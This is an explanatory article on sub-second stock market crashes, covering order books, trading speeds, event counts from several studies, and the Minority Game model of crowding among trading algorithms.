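# Sub-second market crashes and what they show about populations of automated agents

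## How automated markets work faster than people can react

A sub-second market crash is a steep fall in the price of a share or other security that is over before a person can notice it and act. The price usually climbs back almost as quickly. Such falls, and the matching upward spikes, came to public attention in late 2010, when the US market-data firm Nanex searched years of stock-price records for them. They happen on exchanges where programs send most of the orders.

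Sub-second crashes are also of interest outside finance. Large numbers of competing programs have traded with one another on exchanges since the mid-2000s, leaving timestamped records. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) suggested that the behaviour they found in stock prices could also arise in other systems that combine people and machines and run near the limits of human response times. Whether market crashes offer lessons about such systems depends on what causes them, and understanding the competing explanations requires some knowledge of how an exchange works.

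### The order book

For each security an exchange keeps an order book, its list of standing offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. Traders fill the book with limit orders. A limit order is an order to trade only at a stated price or better, and it waits in the book if nobody accepts it. A market order trades at once, at whatever prices the book offers. Here is an invented book for a share that trades at around $50:

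| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $50.06 | 200 |
| Sell | $50.03 | 500 |
| Sell | $50.02 | 300 |
| Buy | $50.00 | 300 |
| Buy | $49.99 | 200 |
| Buy | $49.97 | 400 |
| Buy | $49.90 | 100 |
| Buy | $49.55 | 500 |

Someone who wants to buy immediately pays $50.02, and someone who wants to sell immediately gets $50.00. The two-cent gap is the spread. Virtu's *US Market Structure Monthly* (2026), a bulletin from a large trading firm, reports that the median spread among S&P 500 companies was 0.064% of the share price in April 2026, or about three cents on a $50 share. In the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, the median was more than three times as wide.

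Now a market order arrives to sell 1,200 shares. The first 300 sell at $50.00, the next 200 at $49.99, then 400 at $49.97 and 100 at $49.90. There are no buyers between $49.90 and $49.55, so the last 200 sell at $49.55. The quoted price has dropped by 0.9% without any new information about the company.

The seller loses little. The average price is about $49.90, so the sale brought in $114 less than it would have if every share had sold at $50.00. The last trade looks dramatic on a chart only because so few shares were waiting at the bottom of the book. If one trader then places a new buy order at $49.99, the next sale happens at that price and the chart shows a rebound.

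Liquidity is how much can be traded quickly without moving the price much. In this book, a sale of 500 shares would move the price by one cent. A thin book has few shares near the current price or wide gaps between the prices that have orders.

### Who trades, and where

Many of the limit orders in a modern order book come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and hope to earn the spread. Many market makers are high-frequency traders (HFTs), firms that trade their own money with very fast programs and usually end the day holding almost nothing. Other HFTs look for shares that trade at slightly different prices in two places, or for prices that have drifted from their usual relation. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) cites reports that HFTs accounted for more than half of market volume at the time. Many HFTs have no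 duty to keep quoting when conditions turn bad.

Banks and brokers run a different kind of program, called an execution algorithm, for pension funds and other large investors. A fund with a million shares to sell would sharply lower the price it received if it sold them all in one market order, as the invented order book shows. The algorithm splits the order into small pieces and sends them to the market over hours or days.

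Speed matters to market makers because the price in a limit order can become outdated before they withdraw it. Suppose a share's value drops to $49.90 while a market maker's offer to buy at $50.00 still stands. A faster trader can sell to the market maker at $50.00 and gain 10 cents a share. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, describes this as a race between the traders who have spotted the old price and the firm trying to withdraw the order. It does so in *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), a proposal to repeal one of the central rules of US stock trading.

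That rule exists because a US share has many order books. The SEC counted 17 operating stock exchanges in June 2026, up from eight in 2005, and an eighteenth, the Texas Stock Exchange, opened at the end of July, as Revell reported in *Y'all Street launches* (2026). In January, the three largest exchanges handled over 30% of all trading by value, while ten of the other fourteen handled less than 1% each, according to SEC figures cited in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026). Roughly half of all share volume never reaches an exchange, because brokers and dealers match orders on private venues or take the other side themselves.

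The shares on offer at any moment are spread across many order books. The SEC notes that this can leave few shares at the best price in each book, even when many are available in total. Its trade-through rule, Rule 611, partly addresses this by barring a venue from trading at a price worse than the best price another exchange displays. But the rule does not protect orders deeper in each exchange's book.

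The invented example shows the gap if the seller has 1,500 shares and a second exchange has buy orders for 300 shares at $49.98 and 600 at $49.96. With an intermarket sweep order, which executes on one exchange without being rerouted, the seller can send 300 shares to the second exchange and 1,200 to the first at the same moment. The 300 shares satisfy Rule 611. The other 1,200 sell at prices down to $49.55 on the first exchange, as before, even though buyers on the second would have paid $49.96. The rule may be repealed soon. According to Gayed, the SEC's director of trading expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027.

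### Human and machine reaction times

Johnson and colleagues used two benchmarks for human speed. A chess grandmaster who is paying full attention needs about 650 milliseconds just to recognize that her king is in checkmate. For many everyday tasks, people need at least about one second to notice a signal and physically respond. A trader who has to read a screen, decide that something is wrong and press a key will probably take longer than a second.

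Exchanges were already faster than this range by 2012. Golub and colleagues mentioned a new system at the Singapore Exchange with an average response time of under 90 microseconds (millionths of a second). For the first quarter of 2026, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) reports a median delay of 34 microseconds at the gateway where orders enter its main market through its faster connection, plus about 10 microseconds for the surrounding network. The grandmaster's 650 milliseconds are nearly 15,000 times as long as that total of about 44 microseconds. However, one message in a thousand took more than 4.7 milliseconds.

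The traders' own programs are faster still. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) gives measurements from Eurex, the group's derivatives exchange. The exchange's own equipment set a minimum of 2,787 nanoseconds, or about 2.8 microseconds, between sending out market data and receiving a trader's response. In the most active products, around ten firms responded in under 2,830 nanoseconds, less than 43 nanoseconds above that minimum.

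The fastest trading programs can begin sending an order when the first bit of a market-data message arrives, and they read the rest of the message while the order is being sent. If the message is irrelevant, the program changes the address on the outgoing order so that the exchange's network discards it. Deutsche Börse also keeps the lengths of its customers' cables within 35 centimetres of each other, because a longer cable would delay a firm's signals by a nanosecond or two.

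Activity at these speeds comes in bursts. The CTA Plan's *Key Operating Metrics of Tape A&B U.S. Equities Securities Information Processor* (2026) covers the public feed that combines quotes and trades from all exchanges for shares listed on the NYSE and several smaller exchanges. In the first quarter of 2024, the feed carried 960,000 messages in its busiest second, an average of 960 per millisecond, and 8,700 in its busiest millisecond. Roytburg (2025), in *AI trading is flooding Wall Street*, reported that the NYSE was also processing 1.2 trillion order messages a day, three times as many as four years earlier.

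People write the trading programs, set their limits and can switch them off, but they cannot step in during an event that lasts half a second. Any protection against such an event has to be in place beforehand, in the programs or in the exchange's rules.

### What counts as an ultrafast extreme event

Researchers needed a definition that a computer could apply to billions of price records, and most of the early work took over the one that Nanex had devised. A fall qualifies as an ultrafast extreme event, also known as a mini flash crash, if it meets three conditions:

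1. The price ticks down at least ten times before it ticks up.
2. The whole run takes no more than 1.5 seconds.
3. The price changes by more than 0.8%.

An upward spike has to meet the same conditions in reverse. Johnson and colleagues used this filter to find 18,520 events in US shares between 2006 and 2011.

The thresholds are conventions with some odd consequences. The sale of 1,200 shares in the invented book moved the price far enough and fast enough, but it would not count because the price ticked down only four times. The same sale in a book with eleven occupied levels could count. A move of 0.8% is also relatively larger in some shares than in others. By Virtu's figures, it is more than twelve times the median spread in the S&P 500 but less than four times that in the Russell 2000. The 1.5-second limit is long enough that an alert person could just about take part in the slowest events.

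The definition does not require the price to recover, although it usually does. One well-known exception involved BATS, an exchange operator that listed its own shares in March 2012. As Golub and colleagues recount, the shares opened at $15.25 and fell to a small fraction of a cent within 1.5 seconds. BATS withdrew them from trading later that day.

An ordinary flash crash is larger and slower than a sub-second crash. Prices fall steeply and largely recover within minutes, often across many securities at once. On 6 May 2010, for example, the Dow Jones index lost about 900 points in under five minutes and regained most of them in the next fifteen. People have time to see what is happening during such a crash and to sell or cancel their orders in response, so an explanation that works for one kind of event may fail for the other.

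Golub and colleagues illustrate the smaller kind with a fall in Goldman Sachs's share price on 7 October 2008, three weeks after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. In less than 400 milliseconds, 58 trades on the NYSE lowered the price by $1.89, or 1.6%. They involved 86,000 shares, worth roughly $10 million at a price of around $118. On average, there was a trade at least every seven milliseconds and each one lowered the price by about three cents, so the selling was using up price levels or jumping over them. The price then returned at once to where it had been. A chess grandmaster watching the screen would not yet have understood that anything was wrong. The event was large for its type, since the average one in the four volatile months that Golub and colleagues examined involved 19 trades and about 14,000 shares.

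### One large order or many programs

Golub and colleagues would look for a single seller to explain the 400-millisecond crash. They argue that most of these events occur when one trader sends an aggressive order to one exchange and uses up all the orders waiting there, while buyers deeper in other exchanges' order books go unused. This could happen without any action by other programs in the market. They blame the fact that trading is split among many exchanges and a rule that protects only the best prices.

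In the theory of Johnson and colleagues, many programs watch the same recent prices and choose from a small set of simple strategies. As a result, large crowds of them sometimes buy or sell at the same time without having agreed to, and the price moves sharply.

Programs can also interact by cancelling orders. In another example using the first invented book, someone sells only 300 shares, which uses up the buy orders at $50.00. Market makers' programs treat the sale as a warning and cancel the buy orders at $49.99 and $49.97. Two other programs, built to sell when prices drop, each send an order for 100 shares. The first trades at $49.90 and the second at $49.55. The price falls as far as it did under the order for 1,200 shares, but this time three sellers sold a total of 500 shares and no order was especially large.

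The two explanations can both be partly true, since an order book may be thin when a large order arrives because other programs have just withdrawn their orders. It still matters which one explains most of the crashes. If single orders cause most of them, an exchange or broker can prevent them by checking each order before it reaches the book. If interaction causes them, every program could pass every check on its own and the crash would still happen. The same would be true of any other population of automated agents that people test one at a time.

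The public trading record is more useful than a price chart, but neither can settle the question. The record gives the price, size, time and exchange of each trade but does not name the traders. In the data that Golub and colleagues used, the timestamps are also accurate only to 25 milliseconds, so the 58 Goldman Sachs trades share about sixteen distinct times. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that other explanations might fit their data, and that telling them apart might require information on who was trading and how each exchange works at the millisecond scale.

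## How often sub-second crashes happen

Researchers can count sub-second crashes from trading records that don't name the traders, because Nanex's three conditions use only prices and times. Several research groups have applied these conditions to US shares. Their totals range from 510 to 18,520, mainly because they searched different shares in different years.

### The US counts

Johnson and colleagues report the largest total, 18,520 events between 3 January 2006 and 3 February 2011. The period had about 1,280 trading days, so the market as a whole averaged more than 14 events a day. Their description, "more than one per trading day on average", greatly understates this rate. Shorter events were much more common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000.

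The events were spread unevenly over the five years. Golub and colleagues deliberately picked the months with the most events, September to November 2008 and May 2010. These four months had 5,140 events, more than a quarter of the five-year total. October 2008 alone had 2,919, or about 127 per trading day. Outside the four months, the market averaged about 11 a day.

Other researchers searched fixed lists of shares, so we can calculate a rate per share. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) reports 5,529 events in 478 companies from the S&P 500 during 2007 and 2008. *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events* (Desagre, Laly and colleagues, 2019), a working paper marked as preliminary, reports 510 events in 74 large, medium and small companies during 2008 and 2009. The most recent figures come from *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens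 and Guhr, 2025), which reports 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 across 100 heavily traded shares.

| Count | Shares | Period | Clock precision | Events | Events per share per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | US market | Jan 2006 to Feb 2011 | 1 millisecond | 18,520 | – |
| Golub and colleagues | US market | Sep to Nov 2008, May 2010 | 25 milliseconds | 5,140 | – |
| Braun and colleagues | 478 | 2007 and 2008 | 1 second | 5,529 | 5.8 |
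| Desagre and colleagues | 74 | 2008 and 2009 | 1 millisecond | 510 | 3.4 |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 | 2014 | 1 millisecond | 526 | 5.3 |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 | 2021 | 1 nanosecond | 1,461 | 14.6 |

The counts overlap, so adding them up would count some crashes more than once. A single crash in October 2008 could appear in four of the six rows.

### Why a trend is hard to establish

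According to the last column, these events were almost three times as common in 2021 as in 2014, but 444 of the 1,461 events in 2021 happened in one share, American Airlines, on one day, 28 January. Henrichs and colleagues attribute the surge to a short squeeze, in which traders who have bet on a lower price by selling borrowed shares rush to buy them back as the price rises. Their data cover trading from 4 a.m. to 8 p.m., including the sessions before and after regular hours, so American Airlines averaged about one event every two minutes that day. The highest daily total for all 100 shares together in 2014 was 33 events.

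Without those 444 events, the rate for 2021 drops from 14.6 to 10.2 per share. That is still almost twice the rate for 2014, but this compares only two individual years, and only 81 companies are on both years' lists of shares. The 2021 list adds Tesla, Moderna and Nvidia, whose prices swing more than most.

Event rates for 2007 and 2008 are not directly comparable with those for 2014 because the samples differ. Braun and colleagues allowed each event up to two seconds, and Henrichs and colleagues also ran their search with that limit. The resulting rates are nearly identical, at 5.8 events per share per year in 2007 and 2008 and 5.9 in 2014. If the samples were comparable, this would be bad news, since the earlier period included a banking crisis and 2014 did not. However, the earlier sample covered nearly the whole S&P 500, including less heavily traded shares, which would probably have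 more events. It also excluded any company that stopped trading before the end of 2008, so it has no data on Lehman Brothers.

The studies also covered different hours of the day. Henrichs and colleagues found that most events came soon after the market opened at 9:30 a.m. or soon after it closed at 4 p.m. Desagre and colleagues stopped counting at 4 p.m., so they would have missed the second group.

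The precision of the clocks makes a fairly small difference to the counts. The records for 2007 and 2008 gave times only to the second, so Braun and colleagues spread the trades evenly across each second and extended the limit from 1.5 to two seconds to allow for the error. A burst that took 20 milliseconds could appear to take most of a second. But when Henrichs and colleagues extended the limit in the same way for data with much more precise timestamps, the count rose by only 11% for 2014 and 7% for 2021.

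How the studies treated separate exchanges may matter more. Braun and colleagues counted a fall in one company's shares on three exchanges as three events. Desagre and colleagues pooled the trades from all exchanges before searching. Pooling removes the duplicates, but it can also hide an event. If a share's price collapses on one exchange but stays near its old level on another, the pooled prices jump up and down and never fall ten times in a row. This could partly explain the low rate of 3.4.

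None of these counts goes beyond 2021, so they don't show whether sub-second crashes became more or less common as the NYSE's message traffic tripled.

### Crises, sectors and times of day

The events come in clusters, and the largest clusters occur during financial crises. Of the 510 events that Desagre and colleagues found in two years, 316 occurred in the month after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. That is about 14 per trading day across 74 shares, compared with 0.4 per day in the rest of the two years. On a smaller scale, Henrichs and colleagues noticed that similar days often followed a day with several events.

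The 2008 cluster was concentrated in the companies at the centre of the crisis. Financial companies made up 16% of Braun and colleagues' sample but had 46% of the events, an average of 33 per company over two years. Energy companies averaged 14, and makers of consumer staples averaged three. The number of events also varied widely within finance. Morgan Stanley had 717, more than one for every trading day and 13% of the total for all 478 companies.

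One of the utilities also seems to have had most of its sector's events. The 33 companies had 315 events between them, an average of under ten, but the standard deviation is 42, which is possible only if a single company had around 190 or more. The other 32 would then have averaged fewer than four. So even without American Airlines, a rate per share is a poor guide to a typical share.

Johnson and colleagues put much more weight on the link with finance. The ten shares with the most events in their data all belonged to financial institutions. The researchers compared the events to the tiny cracks that can appear in an aircraft's fuselage before a piece breaks off, which suggests that sub-second crashes might give early warning of a larger failure. But bank shares were also swinging wildly in 2008 for well-known reasons, and wild swings make any fixed threshold easier to cross. A short squeeze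 has the same effect on an airline's shares. The events would be concentrated in bank shares whether they were early warnings or a side effect of the turmoil.

Events also cluster near the open and close. Desagre and colleagues found 33% of them in the first half hour of regular trading and 22% in the last half hour, so 55% of the events took place in 15% of the session. About 16% came in the first five minutes, twelve times as many as if events were spread evenly through the session.

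Some of the clusters are much tighter than that. In Braun and colleagues' data, 4,962 separate seconds had at least one event, and 448 of those, or 9%, had more than one, which is too many to explain by chance. The two years had about 11.8 million seconds of regular trading, and if the 5,529 events had been scattered over them at random, about one second would have had two events. Even if all the events had fallen at random within a single month, only about 30 seconds would have had more than one.

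Eight events happened in the same second, at 10:35:01 on 10 December 2008. All were crashes in the stocks of energy companies. Braun and colleagues write that shared seconds always involved different stocks, but their list for this second has only six companies, because the oil refiner Valero appears on three exchanges. The 9% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often several companies moved together. When they did, the cause could be news about oil, programs that trade the whole sector at once, or programs reacting to one another, and the count does not show which.

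Crashes and upward spikes are about equally common in every US sample. Crashes made up 46% of the events in the months Golub and colleagues examined, 48% in the data of Desagre and colleagues, 54% in 2014 and 56% in 2021. Oddly, spikes slightly outnumbered crashes during the 2008 crisis, when the market was plunging, and crashes outnumbered spikes in 2021, when it was rising. Johnson and colleagues took the near balance as a sign that the events did not simply result from a rule that applies only to falling prices, such as a restriction on short selling.

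Laly and Petitjean compared crashes and spikes over three years of US data and found that crashes were smaller but lasted longer. Crashes were also smaller in 2007 and 2008, averaging 1.39% compared with 1.53% for spikes.

### What the 0.8% threshold counts

Many events are barely large enough to count. Half of those that Desagre and colleagues found were smaller than 1.12%, so raising the threshold from 0.8% to 1.12% would have halved their count.

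Raising the threshold from 0.8% to 1.12%, a factor of 1.4, halves the count. If moves just below 0.8% follow the same pattern, the count grows with roughly the square of volatility, even with no change in how the trading programs interact. Making every price move 1.4 times as large would double the count, and doubling every move would quadruple it.

By this reckoning, volatility would have had to rise sixfold to produce the 36-fold increase after Lehman's bankruptcy. That is a large rise even for the autumn of 2008, so something else probably changed too, and thinner order books are an obvious candidate. But higher volatility alone would have produced a large part of the surge. An analyst who wants to know whether markets have become more fragile first has to remove that part from the raw counts.

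The size condition is also easier to meet when a share is cheap. Quoted prices in the US normally move in steps of at least one cent, so ten downward ticks in a row automatically meet the condition for any share below $12.50, where ten cents is more than 0.8% of the price. A $100 share has to fall by more than 80 cents. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a 14% crash in the bond insurer Ambac in November 2009, which took 25 milliseconds. The share cost only about $1.57, so the crash was a fall of 22 cents over 20 ticks, or about one cent per tick. This is a second reason why a crisis that pushes share prices down to a few dollars makes the test easier to pass.

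One remedy is to scale the threshold to each share's volatility. In *Dark Trading and Financial Markets Stability*, Gonçalves, Kräussl and Levin did this for 1,342 shares on Nasdaq from 2018 to 2020. They divided each day into intervals, shorter for busier shares, and found the largest price move in each. They counted a move as a crash or spike if it was more than seven standard deviations above that share's average for the day. This gave 221,005 events, or 55 per share per year.

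They then excluded every event that had at least 25 others in different shares within a two-minute window, which left 30,942. So 86% of the events were part of something that affected much of the market. The isolated events come to 7.7 per share per year. This is close to the other US rates, but the similarity means little because this definition has no 1.5-second limit. The paper's example is a 1% spike in Procter & Gamble that took 26 seconds, long enough for a person to take part.

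Scaling price moves by current volatility also changes the trend over time. Braun and colleagues cite a study of one-minute US price moves from 2001 to 2013 that counted only those more than four times as large as current volatility. The monthly number declined slightly over this period, which included the rise of high-frequency trading, but large moves in many shares at once became more important. One minute is long compared with a sub-second crash, but the result is a reason not to treat the surge of events in 2008 as evidence of a lasting change.

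Other researchers define an extreme move by its rank. Desagre and colleagues tried a version adapted from Brogaard and colleagues (2018). They divided the trading day into 1.5-second intervals and kept the most extreme 0.1% for each share. This method found 29,358 events in the same 74 shares that had 510 under Nanex's conditions, and the moves were much smaller, averaging 0.44%. The definition largely determines the count, since 0.1% of the sample's 29.4 million intervals is about 29,400. Such a definition is useful for studying how traders behave when prices move unusually fast, but it cannot show whether these moves have become more frequent.

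Fixed intervals can also hide or split a crash when researchers compare only the prices at the start and end of each interval. If a share falls by 2% and recovers within the same 1.5-second interval, the two prices match and the method misses the crash. If the fall spans two intervals, the method records it as two smaller moves. In *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events* (2025), Desagre, Laly and Petitjean, three of the same researchers, proposed a definition based on unbroken sequences of ticks, which gives the exact start and end of each event. They call the choice of method critical, and it affects both the number of events found and the conclusions about high-frequency traders.

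### Counts outside the United States

Sub-second crashes also occur in Europe, but the figures are even harder to compare. Félez-Viñas (2018) studied the leading Spanish and Italian shares from November 2012 to April 2013. Desagre and colleagues (2019) give the totals as 2,105 events in Spain and 947 in Italy, but the daily averages as about 8 in Spain and 17 in Italy. The period had around 125 trading days, so the larger total belongs with the larger average, and they must have swapped the countries in one of the two pairs.

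Whichever count belongs to which country, the rates lie between 47 and 120 events per share per year, since the Spanish index has 35 companies and the Italian one has 40. That is several times the highest US figure. Events in the Spanish and Italian count could last up to two seconds, but judging by the US data, the extra half second probably adds few events.

The same paper cites a count of 65 flash crashes in France in 2013, in the shares of 37 large companies. These lasted 12 minutes on average, so they count as slower crashes.

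At the other extreme, a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found only 40 events in the country's 350 largest listed companies over the 18 months to June 2015 (Aquilina, Eyles and colleagues, 2018, *How do participants behave during Flash events?*). At that rate, an average share would have one about every 13 years. The price reached its extreme in less than a second in only ten of the 40.

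The British definition is far stricter than Nanex's, however. The price had to move by at least 1% and by more than three times its recent average variation, then recover at least half of the move within 30 minutes, with trading volume in the top 5%. The researchers also excluded events that coincided with news, triggered a trading halt on the London Stock Exchange, or affected only one trading venue. Excluding single-venue events might alone remove most of the American events, since Golub and colleagues describe theirs as taking place on a single exchange.

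## The theory that simple algorithms crowd into the same trades

The crowding theory is based on a mathematical model that Johnson and colleagues published with their count of 18,520 events. A version of the study appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2013.

### The rules of the game

The model is a version of the Minority Game, which Challet and Zhang based on Brian Arthur's puzzle about a popular bar with too few seats. People enjoy the bar only if it isn't too crowded. In the market version, traders do best when they are on the less crowded side. Jefferies, Lamper and Johnson, in *Anatomy of extreme events in a complex adaptive system*, give the rules in detail:

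1. Every agent sees the same record of the last m price moves. With m = 3 there are eight possible records, from three falls in a row to three rises.
2. At the start, each agent gets a few strategies at random and keeps them for the whole game. A strategy is a table that lists an action, buy or sell, for every possible record.
3. At each step, an agent follows whichever of its strategies has the best recent score. If none has done well enough, the agent sits out.
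4. The price rises if buyers outnumber sellers and falls if sellers outnumber buyers.
5. The smaller side wins. If 60 agents sell and 40 buy, every strategy that recommended buying gains a point and every strategy that recommended selling loses one.

With m = 3 there are 256 possible strategies, but many of them are nearly the same. Hart and Johnson, in *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games*, use a smaller set in which any two strategies are either exact opposites or agree on half of the records. This set has 2^(m+1) strategies, or 16 when m = 3. Simulations with the smaller set produce almost the same price swings as those with all 256.

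Whether agents crowd into the same trades depends on the ratio of distinct strategies to agents. If there are many more agents than strategies, large groups must share a strategy, and each group buys or sells together.

### How large the swings are

In a market of 100 agents with two strategies each and m = 3, about 12 agents use the top-ranked strategy if the strategies are spread evenly. Its exact opposite ranks last, and on average only 0.4 agents use it, because almost everyone who holds it also holds something better. The two groups partly cancel out, leaving a net crowd of 11.7 agents.

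The other seven pairs of opposite strategies leave net crowds of 10.2, 8.6 and so on, down to 0.8. Hart and Johnson treat the pairs as moving independently, so the squares of all eight net crowds can be added, giving 415. The square root, 20.4, is the standard deviation of the gap between buyers and sellers, which measures the gap's typical size.

The general formulas are easier to read if D stands for the number of distinct strategies, 2^(m+1), and σ for the standard deviation:

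- With fewer strategies than agents, σ lies between N/√(3D) × √(1 − 1/D²) and √2 times that amount. This range assumes two strategies per agent.
- With more strategies than agents, σ is about √N × √(1 − N/D).

| Agents (N) | Moves remembered (m) | Strategies (D) | Strategies per agent | σ | σ if all agents toss coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 16 | 0.16 | 14.4 to 20.4 | 10.0 |
| 200 | 3 | 16 | 0.08 | 28.8 to 40.7 | 14.1 |
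| 100 | 9 | 1,024 | 10.2 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| 200 | 9 | 1,024 | 5.1 | 12.7 | 14.1 |

When agents are crowded, doubling their number doubles the swings, but otherwise it raises them by only about a third. With 10,000 agents and m = 3, σ would be roughly 1,400 to 2,000, compared with 100 for agents who choose by coin toss.

Johnson and colleagues describe an abrupt transition between the two regimes, at around one strategy per agent. The formulas are not useful at that point, because with 128 agents and 128 strategies, the formula for crowded agents gives 6.5 to 9.2 and the other gives zero. In Hart and Johnson's simulations with 101 agents, the swings shrink until m reaches about five or six, where crowds and their opposites nearly cancel, and then grow again towards the coin-toss level. Hart and Johnson write that "phase transition" is not strictly the right term for this, and that their formulas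 are not strict bounds.

### Why fast programs should have few strategies

These formulas don't refer to milliseconds, so Johnson and colleagues make the connection with a separate argument. A program that has to act very fast can't use much information about the past, so m must be small. People trade in many different ways and can override their programs, which adds strategies. Over longer periods there are also more price moves to look at, so m is larger. A University of Miami press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), quotes Johnson's summary: "There are relatively few things that an ultrafast algorithm will do."

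This is plausible, but speed does not obviously force m to be small. A strategy with m = 9 is a table with 512 rows. A program can store the table in advance, and looking up one row takes very little time.

The argument also leaves out that N, the number of agents, falls when people are too slow to take part, which raises the number of strategies per agent. Deutsche Börse found only around ten firms reacting at the highest speeds in Eurex's most active products. With ten agents, there are fewer strategies than agents only if m is two or less. But one firm may run many programs, and slower machines can still act within half a second, so the right N could be far larger. Johnson and colleagues did not estimate N or m from market data.

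### A crash and a rebound without news

The model can produce a crash with no outside trigger. Suppose m = 3 and that, within the agents' memory, three falls in a row have been followed by a rise 12 more times than by another fall. Each time the price rose, most agents were buying, so the sellers won. Strategies that sell after three falls have therefore gained a net 12 points from these situations.

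The price then happens to fall three times in a row. For most agents, the best-scoring strategy is to sell after three falls, so they sell and the price falls again. The last three moves are still all falls, so they sell again. The selling strategies lose a point each round because sellers are now in the majority. After about 12 rounds they have lost their lead and the crash ends. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a round might represent about 2 milliseconds, so this crash would last about 24 milliseconds.

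A rebound works the same way in reverse. If strategies that buy after three rises have also built up a lead, the next three rises set off a run of buying. Without such a lead, the price stays down.

Jefferies and colleagues also describe a more irregular kind of crash, in which the price falls four times, rises once and then repeats the pattern. Nanex's filter, which ends a run at the first uptick, would miss this kind of crash. So if the theory is right, the published counts leave out some of the crashes it predicts.

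Anyone can count past price moves and so, in principle, estimate a crash's duration before it starts. Johnson and colleagues proposed to test this on real crashes in later work. Successful forecasts would be much better evidence for the theory than anything in their paper, because few other explanations give reason to expect them.

### Adding agents that disagree

Crowds cause the damage in this model, so the remedies all add agents that act differently. Johnson and colleagues list three, from the weakest to the strongest:

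1. Add agents with random strategies. This takes almost no knowledge of the market, and it shrinks the events by a factor of up to √2. In the example with 100 agents, σ would drop from 20.4 to 14.4 at best.
2. Add agents whose strategies are the opposite of the most popular ones. This should shrink the events by about a factor of ten, but somebody has to know which strategies are popular. In the example, about 12 agents would be enough to cancel the largest crowd.
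3. Find out how many agents hold each combination of strategies, then add a few agents in carefully chosen places. The price can then bypass the crash entirely.

Other interventions are used only when the risk of a crash rises. Jefferies and colleagues propose tracking the lead of the selling strategies and, when it gets large, keeping the price from producing the record of recent moves that triggers them. *An Investigation of Crash Avoidance in a Complex System* reports that provoking a small reaction early can "immunize" the simulated population against larger ones.

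A regulator would struggle to apply the two stronger remedies, since trading firms keep their strategies secret. It is also unclear whether the remedies are needed. Buyers are in the minority during a crash, so in the model they win. A real firm that noticed the pattern could make money by taking the other side, and the crowd would shrink without intervention. This can't happen in the model because its agents can never acquire a new strategy. Real firms can adopt new strategies, although they may need weeks to notice a pattern that lasts milliseconds.

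More variety does not always reduce the model's swings either. In Hart and Johnson's simulations, raising m beyond about six adds strategies but makes the swings larger. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) found that a mix of different language models overloaded a scarce shared resource more often than agents that decided by independent coin tosses. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) tested 11 language-model agents in a Minority Game. Agents running the stronger of two models did worse than the others once they were in the majority, and private random numbers didn't restore their advantage.

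### The change near one second

The main evidence for the theory is the distribution of event sizes. Price moves over longer periods roughly follow a power law, which means that each doubling in size makes a move rarer by the same factor. Johnson and colleagues fitted a power law to the sizes of all events that lasted at least a certain time, then repeated this with shorter and shorter minimum durations. The fit was very good for events longer than a second but deteriorated quickly as they included shorter ones, with transitions near 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes.

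They interpret this as the point where people stop trading and only machines remain. Crowded agents in the model produce large jumps without the full range of smaller ones, so a power law should no longer fit the jump sizes once only machines are trading. They suggest that crashes and spikes differ because most traders own shares, so they react to a fall as fast as they can but have less need to hurry when prices rise.

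However, the chess grandmaster's 650 milliseconds don't include making a move, and a trader that quick would still have to press a key. If people can't act within 650 milliseconds, their actions can't explain why crashes change character at that duration. The 950 milliseconds for spikes is closer to the time a complete human reaction takes, but according to the paper, people have less reason to react quickly to spikes than to crashes.

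Sample size could explain part of the change. Short events are much more common than long ones, so each reduction in the minimum duration adds many events. A statistical test may not detect that a power law fits imperfectly when there are only a few hundred events, but it will reject the same imperfect fit when there are many thousands. Johnson and colleagues report that other statistical measures also show the transition, which makes it less likely that sample size explains everything.

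The filter can also distort the event sizes. A share that costs $1.57, as Ambac did, has to fall by at least 6.4% to tick down ten times in one-cent steps. If cheap shares are more common among the fastest events than among the slower ones, that difference alone could make the sizes depart from a power law. The filter also helps to explain why short events are so common. A single uptick ends a run, and other traders have much more time to cause an uptick when a run takes a full second.

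Even if events shorter than about one second really do differ from longer ones, that would not show that crowding is the cause. One large order can use up an order book within milliseconds, while a slower fall usually takes a series of decisions, so a mixture of the two would also make fast events look different from slow ones.

According to the press release, the researchers concluded that regulations and mistaken trades were not responsible, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes. The near balance between crashes and spikes is not evidence against Rule 611 as a cause, because the rule applies to both purchases and sales. Price records also cannot show whether someone sent an order by mistake.

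The model shows that crowding could cause crashes, but it can't be used to compare crowding with the main alternative, because it has no order book. Its agents all trade the same amount, and none of them can post or cancel a limit order. So no agent can send an unusually large order, and there is no liquidity to run out.

### What the 2008 crisis adds

Johnson and colleagues also plotted the running totals of crashes and spikes against the S&P 500 from 2006 to 2011 to link the sub-second events with the market's slow collapse. A running total can only go up, and the period contains just one major banking crisis, so the comparison is closer to one observation than to five years of evidence.

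The crowding theory does not easily explain the 36-fold surge after Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy. In the model, swings grow when there are more agents or fewer strategies. It is hard to see why trading programs would have become so much more numerous or simpler during the surge and then changed back. Higher volatility and thinner order books are likelier causes, and the model includes neither.

### Simulations with an order book

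Later researchers built simulations in which rule-following traders send orders to an order book. In Jacob Leal and Napoletano's *Rock around the Clock* (2014), flash crashes appear when high-frequency traders widen the spread and then sell at the same time. The model adds a loss of liquidity to the earlier idea of synchronized selling. When the fast traders cancel their orders more often, crashes become more frequent but shorter.

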